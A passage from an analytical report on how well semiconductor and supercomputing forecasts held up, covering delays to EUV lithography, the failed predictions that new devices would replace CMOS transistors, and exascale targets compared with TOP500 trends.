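The errors shrink down the table partly because later forecasters had less time left to misjudge, so it is fairer to compare the expected wait with the actual one. In most cases, the actual wait was two to three times the forecast. Intel expected six years in 2003, but the industry needed 16. The 2005 forecast in Rhines's list implied six years, against an actual 14, and Wennink expected two years, against an actual five. The roadmap did somewhat better in 2003 and 2005, when its later dates implied waits of ten and eight years, against an actual 16 and 14.

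EUV is a biased sample because it eventually worked, so its delays don't justify multiplying any such forecast by two or three. Multiplying would not have corrected the forecasts for technologies that never took over volume production. In 1997 a SEMATECH task force ranked EUV fourth among candidate technologies, behind X-ray, electron-beam and ion-beam methods. None of those three ever took over volume production, and neither did 157 nm light, which the industry had forecast for 2007 and ITRS had dropped by 2005.

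The sceptics were wrong too. VerWey quotes a keynote speaker who predicted in 2005 that nobody would ever print a wafer for profit with EUV.

### Source power and wafers per hour

Engineers had expected the mirrors to be the hardest part of EUV lithography. The light source was not on the 2001 ITRS list of the most difficult lithography challenges and did not appear there until 2003. The German optics company Zeiss then solved the mirror problem, and the light source became the bottleneck.

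A scanner that prints correctly but slowly is useless to a factory, because its cost is spread over too few wafers. The time for each wafer is

seconds per wafer = overhead + (dose × wafer area) / (source power × share of light that reaches the resist)

The overhead is the time spent loading, aligning and moving the wafer. The dose is the energy that each square centimetre of resist needs. Semiconductor Engineering gives throughputs of about 60 wafers per hour for an 80 W source, 85 for 125 W and 125 for 250 W. An overhead of 14 seconds and 3,700 joules of source light per wafer reproduce all three figures to within about 3%:

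wafers per hour ≈ 3,600 / (14 + 3,700 / source power in watts)

In April 2014, according to Nanowerk, EUV light sources delivered only 10 to 15 W. Volume production needed at least 100 to 125 W, and the goal was 250 W. At 10 to 15 W, the formula gives 9 to 14 wafers per hour. *EUV lithography* (2018), an article on the trade site optics.org, reports a consistent figure of nine for early 2014. A factory would have needed about 14 such machines, at well over $100 million each, to match one with a 250 W source.

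EUV resists also needed a higher dose of light than expected, which reduced throughput further. In 2003 ITRS forecast a dose of 2 to 15 millijoules per square centimetre (mJ/cm²), but around 2016 resists needed about 31. If the throughput figures above assume 20 mJ/cm², the dose the industry then hoped for, a dose of 30 reduces the output of a 250 W machine from 125 wafers per hour to about 100. Analysts cited by Semiconductor Engineering expected 90.

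A more sensitive resist would need a smaller dose of light but would print lines with rougher edges, because photons arrive at random and a smaller dose contains fewer of them. An EUV photon carries 14 times as much energy as a 193 nm photon, so the same dose contains only a fourteenth as many photons. If this randomness were the only cause of roughness, halving the roughness would require four times the dose. SPIE's *The road to extreme-ultraviolet lithography* warned that acceptably smooth lines at a 32 nm half-pitch would need more source power than the targets of the time allowed for, and that finer lines would need still more.

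Progress was nevertheless steady. Shilov reports that in early 2016 four machines worldwide were running with 80 W sources, and ASML had run a source at 200 W for one hour. ASML finished an industrial version of the 250 W source in late 2017.

| Date | Wafers per hour |
|---|---|
| 2006 | 0.05 |
| Early 2014 | 9 |
| Early 2017 | 104 |
| Late 2017 | 126 |
| February 2018 | 140 |

These figures, from *EUV lithography*, imply that throughput doubled about once a year for more than a decade. In 2014, a forecaster with only the first two rows could have extrapolated to 125 wafers per hour around the start of 2018. ASML reached that throughput in late 2017, while its chief executive's promise would have required it by 2016. In this one case, the measured rate of improvement was better evidence than the company's target date, although nobody could have known in advance that the rate would hold.

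The lithography expert Chris Mack told Semiconductor Engineering that chip designers need to know two or three years ahead whether a layer will use EUV, because it changes how they lay out the chip. A short delay in the light source can therefore postpone EUV's adoption by a whole process generation. TSMC left EUV out of its first 7 nm process because waiting for it would have let rivals get ahead.

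### Immersion and multiple patterning

Two techniques kept 193 nm light in use long after its expected end. The first was immersion, which fills the gap between the lens and the wafer with water. Water has a refractive index of 1.44, so the numerical aperture can rise from about 0.93 to 1.35, which shrinks the smallest half-pitch by almost a third. In 2003 ITRS called immersion perhaps the most significant decision ahead, since it could delay 157 nm light or make it unnecessary.

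The second was multiple patterning, which produces lines closer together than a single exposure can. One version splits a layer's lines between two masks, so that the lines on each are widely spaced. It prints and etches one set, then the other, with the second set falling between the lines of the first. The two sets have to line up almost perfectly.

Another version, self-aligned double patterning, needs only one exposure for the lines. The factory prints lines at a pitch of, for example, 80 nm, coats their sides with a thin film and removes the original lines. Two strips of film remain for every line, at a pitch of 40 nm. Repeating the process halves the pitch again, to 20 nm. The result is a regular grating, which the factory has to cut into useful shapes with further masks.

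With these methods available, the roadmap kept postponing the expected end of optical lithography. The 2001 edition listed 65 nm as the last generation it could serve, and the 2003 and 2005 editions listed 45 nm. ITRS's *International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors 2007 Edition Lithography* (2007) moved the limit to 32 nm. Neisser and Wurm reported in *ITRS lithography roadmap* (2012) that the industry had still not chosen a method for 22 nm.

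The extra steps make chips slower and more expensive to produce. Semiconductor Engineering reports that a chip has about 40 mask layers at 45 nm and 60 at 14 nm, and Samsung expected 80 to 85 at 7 nm without EUV. Each layer takes 1 to 1.5 days. According to VerWey, ASML estimates that a 7 nm chip takes nine lithography steps with EUV and 34 without it.

By 2016 chipmakers wanted EUV mainly as a cheaper way to print features they could already make. Intel's head of lithography hardware said that each EUV exposure would have to replace at least three 193 nm masks to be worthwhile. The date of adoption depended on how the changing costs of EUV and 193 nm lithography compared, so each improvement in the older method postponed it. VerWey finds that the success of 193 nm light also made EUV research less urgent.

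The delays were partly foreseeable. In 2003 Halfhill warned that unexpected advances in conventional lithography could delay EUV. IBM, which belonged to the same consortium as Intel, refused to give a date, citing uncertainty about the machines, the supply of flawless masks and the remaining life of the older technology.

### Transistor density during the delay

The 2001 roadmap scheduled a half-pitch of 32 nm for 2013 and 22 nm for 2016, for both memory and logic. Interpolating gives 25 nm for 2015, and ITRS (2015) lists 24 nm for memory and 26 nm for logic in that year. The industry was within about half a year of a schedule drawn up 14 years earlier, using a light source that the 2001 roadmap had forecast would fail at 45 nm. Intel also began producing 32 nm chips on time, in 2009, without the EUV machines that were supposed to print them.

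The 2001 schedule was easier to meet than it looks, because it had returned to the slower three-year cycle. The industry ran ahead of it at first but later lost that lead as processes such as Intel's 10 nm were delayed. Line spacing also doesn't measure cost, and a transistor that needs three times as many lithography steps may be no cheaper than its larger predecessor.

With those reservations, EUV shows that a component can arrive a decade late while the overall trend slips far less. A forecaster in 2003 who considered EUV indispensable and correctly predicted its arrival in 2019 would have wrongly concluded that density was about to stop rising for years. Extrapolating the density trend would have worked much better, because several technologies could raise density and chipmakers invested in whichever was ready.

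Clock speed had no such backup once the supply voltage stopped falling. A forecaster therefore needs to know what could replace a late component, and at what cost, before deciding how much the delay matters.

### High-numerical-aperture EUV

The next generation of extreme ultraviolet machines raises the numerical aperture from 0.33 to 0.55, which reduces the smallest half-pitch from about 13 nm to 8 nm. In 2018 ASML expected these machines in late 2023 or 2024. Hofman's history, published in March 2022, put the first research shipments at the end of 2023 and volume production in 2025.

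The machines arrived on time. Intel received the first one at the end of 2023, and Yen dates their availability to 2024. But chipmakers' plans in 2025 implied that volume production with them would start at least two years after ASML's date. Intel intended to introduce them with its 14A process, which was due to enter early production in 2027, but it also kept a version of the process that did not need them. TSMC said its A14 process, due in 2028, would not need them.

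High-NA EUV machines compete with multiple exposures on older machines, as the first EUV machines did. Hogan (2019), in *Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography Is – Finally – Ready*, reported a warning that the finest layers would need more than one EUV exposure within a few years. Chipmakers can make these exposures with the 0.33-NA machines they already own, and in 2015 ITRS listed both EUV double patterning and high-NA EUV as options for half-pitches below 11 nm. The choice again depends on whether one high-NA exposure costs less than two cheaper exposures at 0.33 NA.

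EUV took six years to go from the first production machine to the first product. At the same pace, the first chips made with high-NA EUV would arrive around 2030, but the interval should be shorter because the new machines use the same kind of light source and build on existing masks and resists.

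## Forecasts that new devices would replace silicon transistors

Some forecasts were more ambitious than those for EUV and expected a new device to replace the silicon transistor, often by about 2020. Almost all processors use CMOS (complementary metal-oxide-semiconductor) circuits, which pair two types of silicon transistor so that one is off when the other is on. As CMOS approached its power limit, governments and companies funded research on alternatives and announced dates for them. None has replaced CMOS in general-purpose logic, although two became commercial memories.

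### Dates and outcomes

In 2005 the US Semiconductor Industry Association chartered the Nanoelectronics Research Initiative (NRI), a university research programme. Its mission, according to Bernstein in *Device and Architecture Outlook for Beyond CMOS Switches*, was to demonstrate devices that could replace the CMOS transistor as a logic switch around 2020. A statement of the mission from EIPBN, a nanofabrication conference, adds that the devices should have a significant advantage over the best possible CMOS in power, performance, density or cost. Roco, of the US National Science Foundation, said the objective was to extend the historical fall in cost by several orders of magnitude beyond the limits of CMOS.

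This was a poorly funded target. PCD&F's *NIST and SRC Research Replacement for CMOS FET* gives a five-year funding goal of $18.5 million for the programme's partnership with the US standards institute NIST, which is less than a fifth of the price of one EUV scanner.

The industry roadmap was more cautious. According to ITRS's *Emerging Research Devices* (2009), its first three surveys of alternative logic devices had found none with a high potential to displace CMOS in the 2020s. That forecast has held so far. The roadmap's central committee then asked its experts to pick one or two candidates for accelerated development, and they chose carbon-based electronics, meaning nanotubes and graphene. The accompanying schedule, reproduced in Hiramoto's *Emerging Research Devices (ERD)* (2010), ran from 2009 to 2024 and treated carbon mainly as a new material for an otherwise conventional transistor.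 ITRS's *Emerging Research Devices Summary* (2013) made a stronger forecast, that carbon electronics and two new kinds of memory would likely be ready for manufacture within five to ten years.

Companies made forecasts too. Hewlett-Packard promoted the memristor, a component that can store a bit without power because its resistance depends on the current that has passed through it. The British start-up Optalysys planned an optical supercomputer. D-Wave and IBM published schedules for quantum processors, with sizes given in quantum bits, or qubits.

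| Date | Forecaster | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | NRI (target) | Devices able to replace CMOS in logic around 2020 | None by 2026 |
| 2007 | D-Wave | 1,024 qubits by the end of 2008 | Over 1,000 in 2015 |
| 2010 | Hewlett-Packard | Memristor memory on sale in about three years | Never sold |
| 2013 | ITRS | Carbon electronics ready for manufacture in 2018–23 | Not in mass-produced processors by 2026 |
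| 2013 | ITRS | Magnetic (spin-torque) and resistive memory ready in 2018–23 | Both in production |
| 2014 | IBM | Nanotube transistors ready soon after 2020 | Not in mass-produced processors by 2026 |
| 2014 | Hewlett-Packard | A computer built around memristors before 2020 | A 2017 prototype with conventional memory |
| 2014 | Optalysys | An optical computer with 17 × 10^18 FLOP/s by 2020 | Not built |
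| 2020 | IBM | Over 1,000 qubits in 2023 | 1,121 in December 2023 |

The two memories succeeded only in a narrow sense. Chipmakers use them mostly as small memories inside other chips, but the goal in the same ITRS chapter was a new technology that would replace SRAM, the fast memory on processors, and possibly flash by 2018. SRAM and flash are still standard. IBM's success in 2023 was also narrow, because the number of qubits is a poor measure of useful computing, and quantum computers are expected to bring large gains only on certain problems.

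Some experts rejected the premise that silicon needed replacing. Nishi (April 2009) stated in *Opportunities and Challenges for Nanoelectronic Devices and Processes* that CMOS scaling was not ending, that 22 nm chips would be made and that a 10 GHz processor would not. All three statements proved correct.

### How the candidates work

A carbon nanotube is a sheet of carbon one atom thick, rolled into a tube about a nanometre wide. Electrons pass through it with little scattering. When the tube is used as a transistor's channel, the path the current takes, it is thin enough for a gate wrapped around it to control the current well. But depending on how the sheet is rolled, the tube is either a semiconductor or a metal, and a gate cannot turn off a metallic tube. According to ITRS in 2009, the purity of sorted tubes was many orders of magnitude below what integrated circuits needed. Even if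 only one tube in a million were metallic, a chip with a billion transistors of six tubes each would contain about 6,000 metallic tubes.

Graphene is the same sheet left flat. Factories could pattern it with ordinary lithography, but it lacks a band gap, the range of forbidden energies that lets a semiconductor block current. The graphene transistors for which ITRS gave an on/off current ratio carried only about 2.5 to 7 times as much current when on as when off. For silicon in 2001, the ratio was about 90,000. Cutting graphene into ribbons narrower than 5 nm opens a gap, but the ribbons' edges then cause problems.

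Tunnel transistors address the leakage that stopped supply voltages from falling. That leakage comes from electrons with enough heat energy to get over the barrier that should block them. In a tunnel transistor, the gate shifts energy levels until electrons can pass through a thin barrier by quantum tunnelling instead. This filters out the hottest electrons, so changing the current tenfold can take less than the 60 millivolts an ordinary transistor needs, which allows a lower supply voltage. The difficulty is getting enough current through the barrier.

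Spin devices store a bit as the direction in which a tiny magnet points. Magnets keep their state without power, and one magnetic gate can compute the majority of three inputs, which would need several transistors in CMOS. But turning a magnet typically takes hundreds of picoseconds, while a fast transistor switches in less than one.

Photonic processors encode numbers in the intensity or phase of light and multiply them as the light passes through a network of waveguides. This suits the large matrix multiplications in neural networks. But light beams barely affect each other, which makes an optical switch hard to build, and optical parts are far larger than transistors. The rest of the computer is electronic and digital, so converting every input and output takes energy.

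### The Nikonov–Young benchmarks

Researchers had been evaluating their own devices under widely differing assumptions. Nikonov and Young (2013), in *Overview of Beyond-CMOS Devices and A Uniform Methodology for Their Benchmarking*, two Intel researchers, applied one set of rules to 13 NRI candidates. They assumed 15 nm dimensions throughout and took high-performance CMOS from the 2011 roadmap's projection for 2018, so the candidates had to compete with future silicon. For each device, they estimated the area, delay and energy of an inverter driving four others, a two-input logic gate and a 32-bit adder. From the adder they calculated

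additions per second per cm² = 1 / (area × delay)

power per cm² = additions per second per cm² × energy per addition

If the power exceeded 10 W per square centimetre, they reduced the throughput in proportion. The table gives their adder results for CMOS and six of the candidates. The fifth column is energy multiplied by delay, a common measure that is higher for slow devices and for power-hungry ones.

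| Device | Area (µm²) | Delay (ps) | Energy (fJ) | Energy × delay (CMOS = 1) | Throughput at up to 10 W/cm² (10^15 additions/s/cm²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-performance CMOS | 63 | 84 | 2.48 | 1 | 4.0 |
| Tunnel transistor, two semiconductors | 84 | 138 | 0.59 | 0.39 | 8.6 |
| Tunnel transistor, graphene ribbon | 84 | 331 | 0.23 | 0.37 | 3.6 |
| Graphene junction | 47 | 110 | 15.5 | 8.2 | 0.65 |
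| Spin-wave device | 2.1 | 12,084 | 0.26 | 15 | 4.0 |
| All-spin logic | 2.1 | 26,261 | 20.8 | 2,600 | 0.48 |
| Magnetic domain-wall logic | 6.8 | 112,820 | 50 | 27,000 | 0.13 |

Only the tunnel transistor made from two semiconductors clearly beat CMOS on throughput within the power limit. Its throughput was 2.1 times as high, a gain equal to about two and a half years of progress at the middle rate in this report's first table. The spin-wave device matched CMOS because its adder is 30 times smaller, but each addition takes 144 times as long, so the device would be useless for a program that has to wait for each result.

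Nikonov and Young favoured the candidates in some ways, by assuming that every device would work as intended and by making optimistic assumptions about materials. They did not expect their estimates to be accurate to better than a factor of 2. The comparison is also unfair to the candidates in other ways, because it leaves out standby power, which a magnetic circuit can avoid by switching off without losing its data, and tests spin devices on circuits that don't use this ability.

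Later work did not change the overall ranking much. Pan and Naeemi (2017), in *Beyond-CMOS Device Benchmarking for Boolean and Non-Boolean Logic Applications*, updated the models. Better simulations raised the estimated performance of several tunnel transistors, while more realistic physics lowered it for the graphene junction and the original all-spin design. They also dropped five of the 13 devices, citing poor performance and a lack of research activity. One was the graphene-ribbon tunnel transistor, which had the lowest energy-delay product in 2013.

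Spin devices did much better at recalling stored patterns with a type of neural network, because a single magnet can add up a neuron's inputs. So their poor results came partly from using an adder as the test.

### Why CMOS kept its place

Silicon transistors improved while researchers worked on their replacements. Intel introduced strained silicon in 2003, stretching or squeezing the crystal so that charge moves through it more easily. New gate insulators followed in 2007. In 2012 Intel began selling chips with fin-shaped transistors (FinFETs), in which the gate covers three sides of the channel and reduces leakage. Samsung started producing gate-all-around transistors, in which the gate surrounds the channel completely, in 2022. Manufacturers kept using silicon wafers and most of the existing factory through each change.

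A new device has to beat the silicon transistors on sale when it reaches the market, many years after the first promising experiment. If silicon transistors get only 8% faster each year, a twofold lead disappears in nine years.

Many of the forecasts also compared a candidate's theoretical performance with the actual performance of silicon products. Hiramoto's table lists a projected speed of 61 GHz for nanotube circuits and a demonstrated speed of 220 Hz, compared with a demonstrated 5.6 GHz for ordinary silicon. IBM had reached about 50 MHz in 2006 with a ring of inverters on a single nanotube, but even that was less than a thousandth of the projected speed.

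Wiring reduces any advantage that remains. In 2009 ITRS reported a model in which nanotube transistors switched 25 to 50 times as fast as 32 nm CMOS under ideal conditions, but only 2 to 10 times as fast with the unwanted resistance and capacitance of real circuits. Pan and Naeemi cite earlier work in which wires accounted for more than half of the delay on a chip's slowest paths. If wires cause half the delay and stay the same, even a transistor with no delay would at most double the speed.

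The hardest part of replacing silicon transistors is meeting all the requirements at once. Nikonov and Young list 13. Five are logical properties, such as amplifying a signal and driving the next device. The rest are size, speed, energy and practical conditions such as room-temperature operation, reliability and tolerance of manufacturing variation. If a device had a 90% chance of meeting each requirement independently, its chance of meeting all 13 would be about 25%. It would still need high yields, and design software with accurate models of its behaviour. Silicon already has all of this, and a new device's laboratory record for one property is weak evidence that it will meet the other requirements.

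### The roadmap's record on changes within CMOS

People often think the industry roadmap predicted improvements to CMOS better than forecasters predicted CMOS's successors. *2009 ITRS ORTC Technology Trends* (Allan, 2010) gives enough dates from the roadmap's 2009 edition to check this roughly.

| Change | Date in the 2009 edition | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Three-dimensional flash memory | 2014 | Samsung in 2013 |
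| Multi-gate transistors such as FinFETs | After 2011 and before III-V channels | Intel in 2012, Samsung and TSMC in 2015 |
| Denser memory (DRAM) cell, 4 units of area instead of 6 | 2011 | Not in mass production by 2025 |
| III-V channels | About 2019 | Not in mass-produced processors by 2026 |
| 450 mm wafers in place of 300 mm | 2014–16 | Abandoned |

In a transistor with a III-V channel, the conducting part is made of a compound such as indium gallium arsenide instead of silicon, so electrons move through it faster. The date for III-V channels comes from a chart in which they were an example of how long a new material takes to reach production.

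Only two of the five forecasts were close. The roadmap also overestimated how quickly transistors would get faster. Kahng reports in *The ITRS Design Technology and System Drivers Roadmap* that the planned speed gain fell from 17% a year to 13%, and then to perhaps 8% when 13% proved incompatible with the leakage limits. The 2015 edition gave 2019 as the earliest date for gate-all-around transistors, three years before Samsung first produced them.

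The contrast is therefore real but weaker than it looks. The roadmap's successes were new shapes for silicon devices, while one of its failures required a new channel material and another required resizing nearly every machine in the factory. The amount of the existing factory that a change leaves in place may predict its success better than whether it counts as CMOS. Five cases are too few to establish this, but it fits the delays of EUV, which required much new equipment.

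### Two-dimensional, nanotube and photonic chips in 2025 and 2026

Two-dimensional semiconductors such as molybdenum disulphide are crystals about three atoms thick that, unlike graphene, have a band gap. In April 2025 a team at Fudan University described a 32-bit processor with 5,900 molybdenum disulphide transistors, running at kilohertz speeds. Two months later a Penn State team reported a simpler computer that ran at up to 25 kHz and used two such materials to make both types of transistor needed for CMOS-style circuits. An MIT group had reached a comparable stage with nanotubes in 2019, when it built a 16-bit processor with more than 14,000 nanotube transistors. All three are laboratory demonstrations, with clock speeds or transistor counts far below those of commercial processors.

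Photonics is closer to the market. The US company Lightmatter reported in 2025 that its photonic processor ran standard neural networks at 65.5 trillion 16-bit operations per second, using about 80 W. That is 0.8 trillion operations per second per watt, compared with a peak rating of about 1.4 trillion for Nvidia's H100 from 2022, also at 16 bits. The German company Q.ANT delivered a photonic computing server to a supercomputing centre in 2025. But most commercial photonics for AI is used to move data between chips, while CMOS circuits do the arithmetic.

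There are good reasons to expect more from these technologies later. Silicon conducts badly once the channel is thinner than about 3 nm, while a layer of molybdenum disulphide 0.7 nm thick still works, so further shrinking may eventually require such materials. The research centre imec has forecast them for the second half of the 2030s. Manufacturers can also make nanotube and two-dimensional transistors at temperatures low enough to add them on top of a finished silicon chip, where they would be useful without outperforming the silicon below. In 2010 Hiramoto reported growing agreement that new devices would merge with CMOS instead of replacing it. Neural networks also tolerate the imprecision of analogue hardware better than most programs do.

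Allan reports a rule of thumb that the first conference papers on circuits appear up to about five years before a product, and the first papers on the device up to about 12. Counting from the 2025 circuits, the rule puts products made with two-dimensional materials on sale by about 2030, but it would also have put nanotube processors on sale by 2024. A demonstration shows that a product is possible but is weak evidence of when it will arrive. For a price-performance forecast that ends in the mid-2030s, it is therefore safer to leave out a successor to CMOS. A successor matters more for very long-range estimates, such as the ceiling on price-performance in Ajeya Cotra's 2020 model of AI timelines.

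## Exascale targets and extrapolations from the TOP500 list

With no successor to CMOS available, supercomputer builders also had to reach their targets with silicon. Their best-known target was exascale. In 2007 the US defence research agency DARPA asked whether an exascale machine could be ready by 2015, while a simple extrapolation of past records gave a date of about 2018. Frontier, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, achieved the first official exascale result in May 2022.

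### The list and its test

The TOP500 list has ranked the world's fastest supercomputers twice a year since 1993. Owners submit results from High-Performance Linpack, a program that solves n linear equations with n unknowns in 64-bit arithmetic. The score is the number of operations this takes, about (2/3) × n³, divided by the running time. Owners usually choose n so that the n × n coefficients fill most of the machine's memory.

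Linpack suits supercomputers well because it involves a lot of arithmetic for each number fetched from memory. LineShine, the Chinese machine that now leads the list, scores 2.198 exaflop/s (2.198 × 10^18 FLOP/s). According to IT-Online's *Chinese debutant is world's most powerful supercomputer* (2026), this is about 80% of its theoretical peak. LineShine also leads on HPCG, a companion test in which most coefficients are zero, but it scores only 0.022 exaflop/s there, or 1% of its Linpack score.

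### The extrapolation to 2018

The leading machine passed 10^12 FLOP/s in 1997 and 10^15 in 2008, when Roadrunner at Los Alamos scored 1.03 petaflop/s. That is a thousandfold gain in 11 years. Forecasters rounded this to a decade, which amounts to one doubling a year, and extended the line:

speed in petaflop/s = 1.03 × 1,000^(years since 2008 / 10)

The table compares this line with the leader of each June list.

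| June | Leader | Extrapolated (petaflop/s) | Measured (petaflop/s) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | Roadrunner | 1.03 | 1.03 | 1 |
| 2013 | Tianhe-2 | 33 | 34 | 1 |
| 2018 | Summit | 1,030 | 122 | 8.4 |
| 2022 | Frontier | 16,300 | 1,102 | 15 |
| 2026 | LineShine | 258,000 | 2,198 | 117 |

The extrapolation was almost exact for five years, so a forecaster checking it in 2013 would have found nothing wrong. *Frontier vs the Exascale Report* (Kogge and Dally, 2022) also dates the break from the trend to 2013. The top-ranked system's speed doubled every 1.8 years on average from 2013 to 2022, and has since taken four years to double once.

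Jonathan Koomey and AMD's Sam Naffziger date the break earlier. According to The Next Platform's *The Supercomputing Efficiency Curve Bends In The Right Direction*, they found that the top-ranked supercomputer's speed doubled every 0.97 years from 2002 to 2009 and every 2.34 years afterwards. The slower rate can't be right for the whole later period, because it implies that speed grew about 47 times between 2009 and 2022, when it actually grew over 600 times.

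Official plans adopted the 2018 date. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Architectures and Technology for Extreme Scale Computing*, the report of a December 2009 workshop, set a target of exascale computers by 2018. *Exascale Computing Technology Challenges* added limits of $200 million and 20 MW. In 2012, insideHPC's *The Exascale Timeframe* described the 2018 date as a stretch goal meant to give the industry a sense of urgency. It chose 2022 instead, which proved correct. Villa, Johnson and colleagues at Nvidia reported that by 2014 the target had moved to 2020 and still required a more than 20-fold improvement in energy efficiency.

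### The 2008 exascale study

DARPA put its question to a working group led by Peter Kogge, a computer scientist at the University of Notre Dame. According to *Frontier: Exploring Exascale* (2023), a paper on Frontier's design, the group met nine times in 2007 and published more than 230 pages in 2008. The group wanted a thousandfold increase in capability over the first petascale machines, in memory and data transfer as well as arithmetic.

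It also set a power limit of 20 MW, for financial reasons. A supercomputer of the time cost about $100 million and lasted five years, and a megawatt of electricity cost about $1 million a year. At 20 MW, five years of power would cost about as much as the machine.

The group then worked out a "strawman", a design meant to test feasibility, using technology it expected in 2013. Each chip had 742 simple cores with four arithmetic units each, running at 1.5 GHz. A cabinet held 384 of these chips, and the system had 583 cabinets:

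583 × 384 × 742 × 4 ≈ 664 million arithmetic units

At one operation per cycle, they would reach a peak of 10^18 FLOP/s. They would draw an estimated 67 MW, giving 14.9 billion FLOP/s per watt, while the goal required 50 billion. The group's other designs needed up to 155 MW. Slides from NERSC, the Energy Department's computing centre at Berkeley, list an earlier estimate of 130 MW based on existing design trends.

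Scientific Computing's *Power a Major Hurdle on Road to Exascale* reported that the group had concluded current trends were "insufficient" for exascale within five to ten years. This forecast was correct, and it was available before the Energy Department adopted 2018 as its target. Some experts were more pessimistic. In slides about the period, Al Geist of Oak Ridge recalls serious concern in 2009 that exascale might not be possible at all.

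### Frontier compared with the study

Kogge returned to the subject in 2022 with William Dally of Nvidia, another member of the 2008 group. They were reviewing their own work, but they listed misses as well as successes.

| | Goal or forecast | Frontier at its debut |
|---|---|---|
| Date | 2015 (DARPA), 2018 (Energy Department) | 2022 |
| Power per exaflop/s | 20 MW (goal), 67 MW (strawman) | 19 MW |
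| Billion FLOP/s per watt | 50 (goal), 14.9 (strawman) | 52 |
| Purchase cost | Under $200 million | Budget limit of $400–600 million |
| Compute cabinets | 583 | 74, each more than twice as large |
| Processing nodes | 224,000 | About 9,400 |

The most important design difference was the number of nodes, the separate computers that the network connects. The strawman had so many that it spent much of its power moving data between them. Frontier needs far fewer nodes for the same work because each combines one conventional processor with four GPUs. The 2008 group expected identical simple cores throughout and did not foresee how many operations a GPU would perform per cycle. It also underestimated how much heat cooling systems could remove. Engineers now cool chips that draw 500 W, while a strawman node was to draw 150 W. The group correctly predicted that clock speeds would stay flat, that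 memory would be stacked in layers and that moving data would use most of the energy.

Kogge and Dally find that Frontier passed the original goal of a thousandfold increase for arithmetic but fell far short of it for memory and data transfer. Memory capacity per FLOP/s at the top of the TOP500 list has fallen more than tenfold since 2008. The *Frontier* paper attributes this to prices. Memory makes up over a quarter of Frontier's cost, so a thousandfold increase was unaffordable. The Energy Department instead aimed to run real applications 50 times faster than its machines of about 20 petaflop/s, and the paper argues that this meets the spirit of the goal.

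Frontier is usable, but it is about as unreliable as the group had feared. The group projected a hardware failure every 24 minutes, or every four hours if components became ten times as reliable. Frontier runs for little more than four hours between failures.

### Horst Simon's bet

In May 2013 Horst Simon, deputy director of Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and an editor of the TOP500 list, gave talks on why exascale would not arrive by 2020. In an interview about the talks, TOP500's *"No Exascale for You!"*, he said it was wrong to extrapolate the list in a straight line because the industry faced a change of technology. Past growth had come from Moore's law and from adding processors, but nobody yet knew which of three competing designs would reach exascale. He had bet Thomas Lippert, head of the Jülich supercomputing centre in Germany, $2,000 or €2,000 that no machine would pass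 one exaflop/s on Linpack by November 2019. The fastest machine on the list at that date reached about 0.15 exaflop/s, so Simon won.

Simon's reasons were less accurate than his date. He estimated that the most efficient machine needed 1 to 2 MW per petaflop/s, so an exascale machine would draw at least 1,000 MW. That estimate fits Japan's K computer, but Titan, the leader at the time, needed less than 0.5 MW per petaflop/s. He also regarded the recent improvement in efficiency as a one-time gain from switching to GPUs and similar chips, and said there was "no more magic", but efficiency rose about 24-fold from Titan to Frontier.

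He also worried that a Linpack run would take five to six days at exascale. Frontier's GPUs have about 4.8 petabytes of memory, which holds a table with n ≈ 24 million. By the formula above, a run of that size takes about 10^22 operations, or two and a half hours. The run is short partly because memory grew much less than speed.

Simon's argument about money was stronger. He argued that power supplies and buildings could not grow as easily as the machines, and that Congress had not provided enough funding. He also predicted that all of the top ten machines would use GPUs or similar accelerators by 2015. That forecast failed because Hazel Hen, a new German machine in the top ten, was built from ordinary Intel processors (HPCwire, 2015). Even LineShine has no accelerators.

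Forecasters with more information were still too optimistic four years later. In January 2017, Metaculus user Greg (2017) asked the forecasting site's members *When will the first exaflop performer appear?* The community forecast from 81 people was 19 August 2020, but the question resolved 21 months later, on 30 May 2022. The Next Platform (2017) reported that exascale projects were aiming for 2020, 2021 or 2022, so the forecast was at the early end of the builders' own plans.

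The official date may also be too late. The Next Platform's *At Long Last, HPC Officially Breaks The Exascale Barrier* (2022) reports that two Chinese machines had passed one exaflop/s, one at a rumoured 1.05, but that their owners never submitted results. If the machines passed it in 2021, as press reports that year claimed, the extrapolation to 2018 was three years early instead of four, and Simon would still have won his bet.

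### Efficiency, budgets and machine size

A machine's Linpack speed is its power draw multiplied by its efficiency, so the growth in speed before and after 2008 can be split into growth in power and growth in efficiency. The power figures for the two older machines are approximate.

| | 1997–2008 (ASCI Red to Roadrunner) | 2008–2022 (Roadrunner to Frontier) |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | 960× | 1,070× |
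| Efficiency | 350× | 120× |
| Power | 2.8× (0.85 to 2.35 MW) | 9× (2.35 to 21.1 MW) |
| Doubling time of efficiency | 1.3 years | 2.0 years |

The largest cause of the delay was slower growth in efficiency, which resulted from the end of voltage scaling. At the earlier rate, the 120-fold gain would have taken nine years instead of 14, and a machine with Frontier's performance and power use would have arrived in 2017. Larger machines partly made up for the lost efficiency. If power had again grown only 2.8 times, exascale would not have arrived until about 2025.

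Budgets were the other constraint. Kogge and Dally point out that Summit, which Oak Ridge installed in 2018, was already as efficient as the strawman, at 14.7 billion FLOP/s per watt. A Summit 6.7 times as large would have delivered about one exaflop/s at about 67 MW, so the extrapolated date was technically achievable. But Summit cost roughly $200 million. The larger version would have cost about $1.3 billion without a discount, plus $67 million a year for electricity at the Energy Department's usual rate. By waiting four years, the department got the same speed for less than half the purchase price and with a third of the power. Suppliers also fell behind schedule on several machines, which caused some of the remaining delay.

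In practice, purchase cost seems to have been a tighter limit than power. Al Gara, then Intel's chief exascale architect, said in 2017 that supercomputing centres had expanded their power supplies so quickly that Intel's bids reached the budget limit before the power limit.

If a leading machine cost $100 million in 2008 and $400–600 million in 2022, a dollar bought 180 to 270 times as much Linpack speed in 2022 as in 2008, or 240 to 365 times as much after adjusting for inflation. The inflation-adjusted figures imply that price-performance doubled every 1.6 to 1.8 years, while speed alone doubled every 1.4 years. Meeting the 2018 target at $200 million would have required price-performance to double every 1.1 years before inflation. Growth in the TOP500 leader's speed overstates growth in price-performance because part of it came from bigger budgets.

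Growth through larger budgets and more power is hard to repeat, because another ninefold increase in power would bring a single machine to 190 MW. Growth in the rest of the list had slowed much earlier. The Next Platform (2015) reported that this growth had been the lowest ever over the previous two years, and TOP500 (2020) described a "flattening performance growth curve" as owners replaced fewer machines.

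### The list in November 2026 and forecasts for 2030

Five machines on the November 2026 list reach at least one exaflop/s. The table uses figures from Tom's Hardware's *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown* (2026).

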